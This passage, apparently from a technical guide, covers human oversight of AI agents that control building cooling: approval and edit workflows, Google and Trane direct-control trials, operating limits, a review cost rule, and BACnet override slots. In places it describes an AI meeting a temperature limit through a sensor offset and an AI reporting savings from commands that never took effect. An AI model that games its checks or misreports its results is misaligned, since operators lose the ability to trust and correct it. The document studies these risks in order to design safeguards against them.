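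Refusals can also fail. In LangChain, a designer can write a rule that decides which actions need review, and the software applies the rule again after the reviewer answers. If the rule then finds that no review was needed, the action runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, a rule might require approval for any rise of 2 degrees or more. The operator refuses a change from 13 to 15 °C, but meanwhile someone has moved the setpoint to 13.5 °C. The rise is now only 1.5 degrees, so the software makes the refused change. LangChain tells designers that the rule must give the same result both times, so it can't depend on live readings like this one.

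### An edited action is a new action

When an operator edits a proposed action, nobody has checked the new value. Suppose a sunny room is at 24 °C, and its terminal box is already at 70 percent of its maximum airflow with supply air at 13 °C. The agent proposes raising the supply air to 15 °C, at which the box would need 86 percent of its maximum airflow to provide the same cooling. An operator who wants to save more energy changes the proposal to 17 °C. The box would then need 110 percent, which it can't deliver, so the room overheats.

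A simple range check would not catch this, because 17 °C is within the 12 to 18 °C range in ASHRAE's example. LangChain checks that an edited action has the right form and rejects errors such as a missing entry, but it skips this check for some tools. The software has to repeat the whole calculation for the new value, including airflow and humidity, and show the operator the new expected effect before making the change. If the operator edits one part of a linked plan, the software has to recalculate the rest as well.

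The system also needs to tell the agent about the edit. LangChain advises reviewers to make only modest changes, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and repeat the action or do something unexpected. By default, the software adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced its action. Without that note, the agent in the office might read the setpoint as 14 °C, find several boxes still reheating, and propose 15 °C again ten minutes later.

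Sending a proposal back with a comment is sometimes better than editing it. In Airflow, reviewers can ask for changes, and the agent then produces a new version. By default, they see at most five versions before they have to approve or reject. Sending a proposal back suits a plan with many connected parts, which the agent can rework as a whole. Editing is quicker when the operator only needs to change a single number and already knows the right value.

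### Do edits improve the result, or only its acceptance?

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers. The best-known evidence comes from forecasting, not buildings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average and used only information that they also had. More accurate forecasts earned them more money.

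In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32 percent of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76 percent among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. In the second experiment, with 816 people, even a very small amount of control made a large difference. Forty-seven percent of people chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

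The third experiment, with 818 people, is the most useful for judging the edits themselves. In the first round, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned people at random to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or adjust it freely. Small adjustments made no clear difference to accuracy, and free adjustment made it worse. People then saw their results and chose a method for a second round:

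| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows is small enough to be chance. People also chose their own methods in the second round, which makes it weaker evidence than the first, but its results point the same way. Letting people edit the forecasts helped because it persuaded more of them to use a model that forecast better than they did. Their edits did not improve the model's forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the edits often made them worse.

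In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with 157 students in Germany, who forecast the price of an invented share. The proportion who chose the algorithm rose from 44 to 69 percent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to €5, on a share worth about €100. The average error was €13.40 for people who used the algorithm unchanged and €13.52 for those who could adjust it, compared with €18.28 for people who made their own forecasts. In a third group, who could influence one of the algorithm's inputs but not adjust its forecasts, 58 percent chose it, which was not a statistically significant increase.

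An edit button may stop operators from switching off an agent whose proposals are good, but it could also make them more willing to accept a poor agent. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people forecasts from another person instead of an algorithm, with the same stated average error. The ability to adjust those forecasts raised their use from 21 to 41 percent, about as large an increase as for the algorithm. A control that lets operators move a setpoint by half a degree might win their agreement without giving them any real influence over the building.

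The experiments probably underestimate what a good operator can contribute, because the participants had no information about the students that the model didn't have. An operator may know that the top floor is hosting a conference or that a sensor sits beside a coffee machine. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the person has important information the algorithm lacks.

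People differ in how well they overrule an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in which judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have.

An edit form could therefore include a field for what the operator knows that the agent doesn't, and store the answer with the original value, the edited value and what happened afterwards. The owner still wouldn't know how the original value would have turned out. For low-risk changes, they could apply the agent's value on some days and the operator's on others, chosen at random, and compare energy use and complaints.

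## When can preset limits replace approval of each action?

In the best-known case, Google stopped approving each AI action in its data centres and relied on operating limits instead. It made the change because approving and carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much of its operators' effort. Operators of ordinary buildings have no more time to spare, although their cooling demand is less steady than that of a data centre, where computers give off heat day and night.

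### From recommendations to direct control

The first version, built with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, only recommended settings. Neural networks trained on sensor records predicted how efficiently the data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would breach operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent, according to *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016).

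Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. In doing so they learned, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines could save energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they also complained about the work and asked whether Google could get similar savings without it.

By 2018 the AI was acting directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many possible actions and sent the best permitted ones to the data centre. That makes 288 rounds a day, too many for anyone to approve. The developers also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings in return. They added eight safety mechanisms:

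| Mechanism | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The AI drops any action in which it has low confidence | Before the action |
| Two-layer verification | The AI's software checks the action against the operators' limits, then the local control system checks it against its own | Before the action |
| Constant communication | The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site stay in contact | During AI control |
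| Continuous monitoring | Software watches for breaches of the safety limits | During AI control |
| Automatic failover | After a breach, the system moves to a neutral state | When AI control ends |
| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes to the equipment | When AI control ends |
| Backup rules | Conventional control rules take over | When AI control ends |
| Human override | An operator's command outranks the AI's | At any time |

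Only the override needs a person at the time of the action. The other safeguards rely on limits and backup rules that people write beforehand. The two checks before the action cover different failures. The uncertainty estimate comes from the AI, so it helps little when the AI is confident and wrong. The local check still works in that case because it tests the command itself.

Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. They measured energy per unit of cooling against the period before AI control, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 40 percent from 2016. The announcement includes no comparison with similar days under ordinary controls and no count of how often the failover operated.

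One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to save energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal. Experts might refuse actions that surprise them, so requiring approval for each action could have prevented some of Google's best energy savings.

### Trials in ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google then tested a similar system in two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions. One site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the AI ran the chiller plant, which chills water for the air handlers.

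For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional control sequence ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The AI used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less at the mixed-use site. This is better evidence than Google's own figures, because the two methods alternated and engineers had tuned the conventional sequence beforehand. But both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the AI had fewer options.

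Nobody approved individual actions in these trials. An operator turned AI control on with a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional sequence if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a different AI in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The data centre's operator let it control four cooling units in a room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. Cooling efficiency improved by 14 to 21 percent, and the researchers saw no safety violations in more than 2,000 hours. This is encouraging, but the trial was short enough that, if violations occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 a year.

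Companies are now selling or testing similar systems. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google announcements, runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for data-centre cooling. On its product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, Phaidra claims that the software cut temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C in production tests, and that it responds in seconds where older controls took minutes. People cannot approve each action at that speed. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes another trial of direct AI control, due to start in July 2026.

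Independent evidence is growing more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### How to build operating limits

An operating limit can apply to a command or to its result. Software can guarantee a limit on commands because it can block any value outside that limit. The Trane system had 59 limits on commands. It also had 24 limits on results, such as water temperature, and could only try to meet these by predicting the effects of its commands.

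At each step, the system generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the result of each combination. The software discarded any combination whose predicted result came too close to a limit, using a wider margin when their predictions differed. From the rest, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5 percent of the time, it tried a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result.

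The simplest limits on commands are an allowed range and a maximum rate of change. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, combine the two in a formula for the fans and valves on a Google server floor:

new value = max(lowest, min(highest, old value + change))

A preset limit can also cap the size of each change, up or down. Suppose the office's air handler has an allowed range of 12 to 18 °C and a maximum change of 0.5 °C every ten minutes. If the agent commands a change from 13 to 15 °C, the setpoint takes 40 minutes to get there. If a fault makes the agent command 25 °C, the setpoint rises at the same rate and stops at 18 °C. This gives the operator time to notice and avoids large jumps, which Lazic and colleagues warn may wear out the equipment.

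A fuller set of limits might look like this. Apart from the range, which comes from ASHRAE's example, the office figures are invented.

| Limit | In a real system | For the office air handler |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Chilled water between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C) at one Trane site | Supply air between 12 and 18 °C |
| Rate of change | A cap on each 30-second change to fans and valves at Google | 0.5 °C every ten minutes |
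| Minimum run time | No chiller turns on and off more than once every two hours at a Trane site | The fan runs for at least 30 minutes once started |
| Excluded equipment | The order in which the Trane chillers start | Smoke dampers |
| Independent local check | Trane's building management system can change an unsafe command | The air handler's own controller refuses anything outside 12 to 18 °C |

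The minimum run time caused trouble because the software had to know, before turning off a chiller, whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore let fixed rules decide how many chillers to run and left the faster decisions to the AI. They also excluded the chillers' starting order from the AI's control because its effects take weeks to appear. Exclusion is useful for dangerous equipment and for any action whose consequences arrive too late for the software to predict.

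The local check should be separate from the AI and simple enough to test. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in an occupied house where a fixed layer of software blocked every setpoint below 17 °C, whatever the AI's output. A check can also correct a command instead of blocking it. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a simulation study of data centres, tested software that makes the smallest change needed to keep an action safe. An AI with this software had 94.5 to 99 percent fewer safety violations than one that had only received penalties for violations in training.

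Such penalties only make a bad action less likely, though suppliers may describe them as limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that penalties give no hard guarantee at each step. Some researchers instead try to prove that a trained controller will stay within its limits. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certified a home controller this way, with a margin of about 2 °C. They certified the controller that did best on comfort, but the 27.6 percent energy saving they report came from a different one. A buyer should ask whether each limit is in separate code or only in the training, and whether the certified version is the one on sale.

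### When is a review worth its cost?

Limits make approval unnecessary when a review would cost more than the harm it prevents. A review is worth its cost if

**p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · B**

Here p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. On the other side, c is the cost of the review and delay, f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good proposal, and B is the benefit lost by refusing it.

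The rule comes from comparing the average value of an action with and without review. Without review, the average is (1 − p) · B − p · L. With review, it is (1 − p) · (1 − f) · B − p · (1 − d) · L − c. Review is worthwhile when the second minus the first, p · d · L − (1 − p) · f · B − c, is above zero.

All the numbers in these two cases are invented:

| | Routine setpoint change | Chiller restart |
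|---|---|---|
| Chance the proposal is wrong (p) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss (L) | $200 | $40,000 |
| Cost of review and delay (c) | $3 | $10 |
| Chance of refusing a good proposal (f) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Benefit lost by refusing it (B) | $5 | $50 |
| **Average loss prevented** | **$2.40** | **$240** |
| **Average cost of reviewing** | **$3.25** | **$12.48** |

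Reviewing the setpoint change wastes about 85 cents each time, while reviewing the restart gains about $228. The restart is less likely to be wrong, but a wrong restart costs 200 times as much as a wrong setpoint change.

The setpoint result is sensitive to the assumed loss and error rate. Review would become worthwhile if the loss were $271 instead of $200, or if 2.7 percent of proposals were wrong instead of 2 percent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a general mathematical model of people checking AI work, in which a small change in ability can likewise switch the best choice between checking and not checking. Close to the switching point, though, a wrong choice costs only a few cents per action.

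The restart result is much more robust. Review would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only one wrong restart in 30, which matters because people often miss wrong recommendations. It would stop being worthwhile if the delay cost more than about $237. In a data centre on a hot day, a delay of only minutes might cost that much, in which case the operator would need a restart rule approved in advance.

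The cost c should include the time taken from other reviews as well as the reviewer's wages. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) explains, for AI systems generally, that time spent checking reliable work is not available for checking fragile work. An operator who spends the morning approving half-degree changes may review the chiller restart less carefully.

Comparing the value of an answer with the burden of asking is an old idea in decision theory. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies it to robots that can ask a person for help after a failure. In its example, the person answers correctly 80 percent of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, and act without asking if it is right 80 percent of the time. The greater the burden of asking, the less often the robot should ask, and at the greatest burden tested it should never ask.

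A narrow range and a slow rate of change reduce the possible loss, L, and an independent check reduces p by stopping some wrong proposals before they reach a reviewer. If limits cut the possible loss from a setpoint change from $200 to $50, review would prevent an average loss of only 60 cents. Temperature limits don't reduce the loss from a damaged chiller in this way.

### Sorting actions by risk

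Nobody will estimate six numbers for every action, so the owner has to sort kinds of action in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which covers software agents in general, describes software that first blocks every action on a forbidden list, then allows every action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

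In the office building, the forbidden list would include disabling smoke control and changing the agent's own limits. The low-risk list would include supply-air changes within those limits. A person would decide whether to restart a chiller after a fault or unlock the server room for a contractor. The main advantage of this order is that a person would also decide on any action nobody had anticipated.

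*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a shorter test for agents in general, which refers an action to a person if its chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible or if it costs more than a set amount. Unlike the review rule, this test requires a person to review every irreversible action, however small. Some of those reviews will be unnecessary, but the precaution is sensible where the owner has only a rough idea of the possible loss.

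The categories need enough detail to separate actions that look alike, such as a scheduled chiller start, which may be routine, and a restart after a fault, which is not. But every extra category is another rule someone has to keep up to date.

### What if the limits are wrong?

Writing limits is difficult even for people who know the building well. The facility managers in the Trane trials could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one. Some of their limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action. Others banned actions that the conventional sequence took. Luo and colleagues also found that some sensors used different units from the limits.

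Most of the reported errors made the limits too tight. These errors are easy to find because the AI stops, or its choices look worse than those of the conventional control sequence, and someone investigates. A limit that is too loose gives no such warning until something goes wrong.

A faulty sensor can have the same effect as a loose limit. At one point, the AI had to keep the water supply at or below 45 °F, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, so that the main pipe's sensor read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success because they took the chiller's sensor to be the faulty one. If the main pipe's sensor had been faulty instead, the same setting would have supplied water 2 °F too warm while the system appeared to meet its limit.

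Approving each action would not have solved this, because the approver would have seen the same false reading. A second sensor would help more. The best protection against loose limits is to start with narrow ones and widen them as evidence builds up, as Google planned to do and as the operator of the Chinese data centre did. The owner should have a named person approve each widening.

### What if small steps add up?

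A limit of 0.5 °C every ten minutes would still let the office's agent raise the supply air temperature from 13 to 18 °C in 100 minutes. No single step would do much harm, but on a humid day the ten steps together could leave the air damp across the whole floor.

The owner will miss this if they apply the review rule to one step at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a wrong step could cause a loss of $50 but a wrong climb could ruin $2,000 of stored paper. If the other figures are the same as for the routine change, reviewing one step prevents an average loss of 60 cents and costs about $3.25. Reviewing the whole climb once prevents an average loss of $24 and costs about $5.45, even if the climb's benefit is ten times that of one step. The owner should therefore require approval for the climb and let the individual steps proceed without it.

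Preset limits should include one on total change. For example, the agent might move the setpoint by up to 2 °C in a day before it has to ask for approval. Limits on results also help, because a humidity limit applies whatever caused the humidity. So do limits that cover linked settings together, such as supply temperature and duct pressure.

Requiring approval for each action is no safer than presetting a limit on the size of each change. An operator who sees ten half-degree requests one at a time could reasonably approve each of them, even though together they can move the temperature setting by five degrees.

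### What if the building changes?

A preset limit may become wrong as conditions change. *Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026) lists hybrid work, new seating plans, the seasons, drifting sensors and ageing equipment among the changes that can make a model inaccurate while its confidence stays high. An agent that refers decisions to a person only when its confidence is low would then act without review. In the Trane trials, chillers became less efficient as dirt and scale built up, then improved immediately after cleaning. Engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment.

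Luo and colleagues retrained their AI every day, which kept its predictions up to date but did not update the limits that people had written months earlier. Daily retraining also carries a risk, because some of the new data come from the AI's own actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of this kind of feedback loop and spreads to the others.

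Limits on commands, such as an 18 °C maximum, hold even if every prediction is wrong, but they still need an expiry date. The office's owner could review them each season and whenever a tenant moves, a contractor replaces equipment or someone recalibrates a sensor. Between reviews, software can compare predictions with results and return the building to its conventional control sequence if the gap grows.

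A log of mistakes can also show, though only roughly, when a routine action needs approval again. If 2 of the last 100 setpoint changes were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent, a range that includes the 2.7 percent switching point.

A good record is almost no help in deciding whether to drop approval for rare and expensive actions. With the invented figures for the chiller, reviewing each restart remains worthwhile unless fewer than about one in 1,900 is wrong. Showing an error rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take nearly 5,800 restarts without a mistake, or about 110 years at one restart a week.

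## How does an operator take control from the automation and give it back?

Where preset limits have replaced approval, the operator relies on the override. It must take priority over the AI's later commands and end when the operator has finished. In many buildings this depends on BACnet, an ASHRAE protocol that lets controllers and software from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands.

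### Sixteen slots for one value

Several people and programs may try to set the same point. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician. BACnet therefore gives many points sixteen slots, each of which can hold one command. The controller carries out the command in the lowest-numbered slot that isn't empty. Commands in the other slots stay there but have no effect.

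To release a command, a person or program writes NULL ("no value") to its slot. The next command in order then takes over. If all sixteen slots are empty, the controller uses a default value stored with the point.

Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, from a maker of controllers, lists the uses that BACnet assigns to the slots. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) shows how another manufacturer has filled some of the gaps:

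| Slot | Use in Beckhoff's list | Use in Johnson Controls' list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | The same |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | The same |
| 3–4 | Available | User-defined |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times | The same |
| 7 | Available | Heavy equipment delay |
| 8 | Manual operator | The same |
| 9–14 | Available | User-defined |
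| 15 | Available | Scheduling |
| 16 | Available, and used when a command states no priority | Default |

An operator's command at slot 8 overrides the schedule and any AI in slots 9 to 16, but not commands in slots 1 to 7. For example, if the operator tries to stop a chiller that has just started while a minimum run time is active at slot 6, the chiller keeps running, and the operator may think the override has failed. The screen should show which slot is in force and why.

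Life safety commands take priority, so a fire alarm's command at slot 2 closes a damper that someone has left open at slot 8.

The numbering ranks the slots but doesn't restrict who can use each one. The program that sends a command also sets its priority, so an AI could in principle write at slot 1. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a system in which people can command or release only the slots their user privileges cover. The AI's account needs the same kind of restriction, ideally to a single slot. The installer should also check that the slot exists, because some of Beckhoff's software blocks offer only five of the sixteen.

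### The supply-air setpoint, command by command

In the office, the schedule writes 13 °C at slot 16, the AI writes 15 °C at slot 12 and the operator writes 14 °C at slot 8. The default is 12 °C.

| What happens | Slot 8 (operator) | Slot 12 (AI) | Slot 16 (schedule) | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule writes 13 °C | empty | empty | 13 | **13 °C** |
| The AI writes 15 °C | empty | 15 | 13 | **15 °C** |
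| The operator writes 14 °C | 14 | 15 | 13 | **14 °C** |
| The operator releases | empty | 15 | 13 | **15 °C** |
| The AI releases | empty | empty | 13 | **13 °C** |
| The schedule releases | empty | empty | empty | **12 °C** |

When the operator releases the override, the setpoint goes to the AI's 15 °C, not the building's original 13 °C. An operator who stepped in because a meeting room felt clammy may have expected the schedule to return. To restore the schedule, they also have to clear the AI's value from slot 12 and stop the AI from writing there again, or it will refill the slot in its next round. A button marked "Stop AI" should do both.

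Typing 13 °C at slot 8 sets the right temperature for now, but the setpoint will stay at 13 °C in the evening, when the schedule is supposed to change it.

The AI can also keep writing commands while the operator is in control. If it changes its command to 16 °C at noon, the change has no effect until the operator releases slot 8 at two o'clock, when the building switches to a setpoint it hasn't had all day. Before a release, the screen should therefore show the value that will take over, who or what wrote it, and when.

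### What if the AI writes to the wrong slot?

If the AI and the operator both write to slot 8, the AI can erase the operator's command. An installer might give the AI this slot because commands there take priority over the schedule and nearly everything else. Suppose the operator writes 14 °C at 10:00 and the AI writes 15 °C at 10:05. The newer command replaces the older one, so the override ends after five minutes and no slot still holds the operator's 14 °C.

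Releasing a command can also go wrong. Suppose the operator writes 14 °C to slot 8 again after the AI's last command. If the AI then clears the slot when its plan ends at six, it deletes the operator's command. Before then, anyone who sees the AI's command in slot 8 may also mistake it for a colleague's and leave it in place.

An AI can end up writing to slot 16 by accident if its programmer leaves out the priority number, because, according to Beckhoff, a command that states no priority goes there. Suppose the schedule writes 13 °C to that slot at 7:00 and the AI overwrites it with 15 °C at 9:00. If the schedule writes again at noon, it overwrites the AI's change. If the AI instead clears the slot at 11:00, the schedule's 13 °C does not come back, and the setpoint drops to the default of 12 °C until the schedule next writes.

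The same mistake has a different result in a system that follows Johnson Controls' list, where the schedule uses slot 15. The AI's 15 °C then has lower priority than the schedule's 13 °C, so it has no effect even though the controller accepted it. The AI may report a saving from a change that didn't happen. To catch this, the software has to read back the setpoint in force, not just confirm that its command arrived.

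A slot between 9 and 14 avoids all of these problems under either manufacturer's list, as long as nothing else uses it. A building with two AI products needs two slots, and someone has to decide which product takes priority. Some points have no slots, so each new command overwrites the last, which makes reversing an action harder.

### Switches that work without the network

Priority slots help only if the operator's computer can reach the controller. For fans and pumps, the usual physical alternative is a hand-off-auto switch on or near the motor's starter. In "auto", the motor follows the building automation system; in "off", it stops; and in "hand", it runs regardless of software commands. Because the switch acts on the motor's own control circuit, it works without a server, network or password.

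A local panel can do the same for a whole air handler, including its valves and dampers. This independence matters most for the firefighters' smoke-control panel, because a fire can destroy network cables or cut the power to a server while the crew still needs the fans.

Setting a motor's switch to "hand" bypasses protections that exist only in software, including any limits on the AI. Engineers should therefore wire essential protections, such as a cut-out that stops the fan before a water coil freezes, so that they work in every switch position except "off". The switch should also report its position. Otherwise the system may command a fan to stop and show it as stopped while it is still running and using electricity. An AI that learns from results could also learn that its fan commands have no effect.

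The lighting system at Minnechaug Regional High School in Massachusetts had no such manual override. According to NBC Boston, the software that ran the school's roughly 7,000 lights failed on 24 August 2021, and the lights stayed on day and night for nearly a year and a half. The district had designed the system to turn the lights on if anything went wrong, which is a sensible default for an emergency such as a fire.

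As a workaround, teachers took bulbs out of classroom fixtures, and staff used circuit breakers to turn off some of the outside lights. Switching off other breakers would have left whole sections of the building in the dark, as WBUR's *There is a light that never goes out in a Wilbraham school* (2023) reported.

*Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* (Kennedy, 2023) attributes the failure to malware on the lighting server. The district estimated the extra running cost at $2,000 to $5,000 a month, or $36,000 to $90,000 in total, and the repair at about $60,000. It blamed the long delay partly on the pandemic and parts shortages. The replacement has a manual override.

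The automation may still have paid for itself. The district said it had saved $2,000 a month for ten years, or about $240,000, while the failure cost $96,000 to $150,000 in total. The case is a good argument for buying wall switches with automated lighting, rather than for avoiding the automation.

Alarms need the same independence, since an operator won't know to take over equipment without being told that something is wrong with it. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that an outage in November 2026 blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme-park hotel and 15 guests were injured. An alarm that protects people should sound on site, even if it also sends a message through a cloud service.

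### The override nobody released

Suppose a technician sets a fan to full speed at slot 8 to trace a noise, finds a loose panel and leaves without releasing the command. The fan may run at full speed all winter, even if an AI at slot 12 keeps calculating better speeds, because slot 8 has priority.

Lin and colleagues put this problem second on their list of ten correctable problems. One of the software companies they worked with chose to build the correction because its clients misused manual overrides so often. But that is one supplier's impression, and measured figures are hard to find.

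Two large American studies measured how common operational problems and equipment faults are in buildings. *Prevalence of typical operational problems and energy savings opportunities* (Katipamula, Underhill and colleagues, 2021) covers 151 buildings and reports that each of the 20 most common opportunities for improvement was present in 23 to 74 percent of them. Its summary gives no separate figure for overrides. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses fault reports from more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. On an average day, 40 percent of air handlers had at least one reported fault.

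The most common fault, which affected 55 percent of air handlers at some point, was a supply-air setpoint that didn't match the measured conditions. A forgotten override can cause this, but so can a broken valve or warm water from the chiller. Crowe and colleagues sorted faults by the part or reading affected, so faults caused by overrides are probably spread across several categories.

An owner can measure the problem more easily in a single building. Software can read slot 8 of every point, list the ones that aren't empty and record how long each command has been there. It also has to check other places, because buildings store overrides in different ways. Some use a separate value that is 1 for manual and 0 for automatic. The correction that Pritoni and colleagues tested changed a setting called "out of service".

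The software must also release the override by clearing slot 8. Lin and colleagues describe the correction as changing the priority from 8 to 16, but a new command at slot 16 has no effect while the old one remains in slot 8, which has higher priority.

Pritoni and colleagues' correction cleared the overrides on all seven pieces of equipment they tried it on, at two sites. But these were test overrides, so the software never had to distinguish a forgotten override from one that somebody still needed. Because a filled slot looks the same in both cases, recording who set the override and why would help more than a better algorithm.

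The only energy figures for clearing overrides across whole buildings come from Utilivisor, a company with an interest in the result. *The Impact of Manual Overrides on System Efficiency* describes a client's campus where a power cut reset every system and wiped out years of manual overrides. The load on the chillers then fell by 6 percent and the buildings' consumption by 8 to 25 percent, adjusted for outdoor temperature and humidity. Utilivisor had helped to optimise the campus a few years earlier, and the reset may have changed other things. The figures show that forgotten overrides can waste a lot of energy on a badly affected site, but they aren't a fair estimate for an ordinary one.

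### Overrides that expire

An override is harder to forget if it has an end time from the start. MEP Academy, a training site for building trades, recommends timers that end overrides automatically, a log of every override, alerts for long ones and regular audits.

US energy codes commonly set a two-hour limit on a related override, the button that lets someone working late turn the heating or cooling back on. Two hours suits that purpose because the person is in the building and can press the button again. An operator's command at slot 8 may need to last longer, for example until evening if it overrides the supply air on a humid afternoon, or until a replacement arrives if it covers for a broken sensor.

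Time limits seem to help with the buttons people press to run heating and cooling after hours. *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot*, published in Buildings, reports that a site in Auckland replaced anonymous buttons that had no time limit with a system of time-limited bookings under the user's name. The electricity used for after-hours heating and cooling, relative to the building's size or use, fell by 48 percent. It's unclear how much of the drop came from the time limit and how much from people knowing that others could see who had made the request.

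A BACnet command normally stays in its slot until something clears it, so an override needs a separate timer to end it. The timer should run in the building, preferably in the controller that holds the command. If it runs in a cloud service and the connection fails, the override will continue past its end time and nobody will get a warning.

Some overrides should not expire automatically. If a technician has stopped a fan to work on its belt, an automatic release could start the fan while the technician's hand is inside it. No software override is safe enough for that job, even without a timer, so the technician should cut the power at a local isolator and lock it. For an override that protects equipment, such as keeping a leaking pump off, the system can send a reminder at the end time and leave the command in place until someone responds. Automatic release is the better default for comfort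 overrides.

The AI's own commands need an end time too. Suppose the AI writes a setpoint of 15 °C at 9:00 and loses its connection at 9:30. The command stays in slot 12 because the program that should release it is offline, so the setpoint is still in force in the afternoon, when the weather is too warm for it.

Pritoni and colleagues had their software send a regular "heartbeat" signal to the building automation system. If the signal stopped, the building returned to its old control sequence. But a heartbeat shows only that the software is connected, and connected software can still be using yesterday's weather data. The AI should also have to read fresh data and renew its command, say every 30 minutes.

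A program that takes over equipment for a short test should release it as part of the same routine. The Berkeley software that tuned a heating valve released control at the end of its test, so nobody had to remember to do it.

### Handing back without a jump

Even a correct release can cause a sudden change. When the operator clears the 14 °C at slot 8, the AI's 15 °C takes effect at once. The limit of 0.5 °C every ten minutes doesn't prevent this jump if it applies only to what the AI writes, because the 15 °C is already in the AI's slot.

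One solution is to set slot 12 to 14 °C just before the release and then let the AI raise it in steps, which takes 20 minutes. It's more reliable to have the controller limit how fast the active setpoint can change, whichever slot it comes from. This limit also covers overrides that expire at night and commands that disappear when a connection fails. Google's smooth transfer out of AI control has the same purpose.

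The problem is worse when the operator has taken over a valve directly, because the controller keeps trying to correct an error that it can no longer influence. With invented numbers, the office's cooling valve might follow this rule:

**valve opening (%) = 5 × (air temperature − setpoint) + running total**

The running total grows by 0.5 percentage points a minute for every degree the air is too warm. It lets the controller reach the right valve opening when the first part of the rule isn't enough. At the start, the air is at its setpoint of 13 °C, the running total is 50 and the valve is half open.

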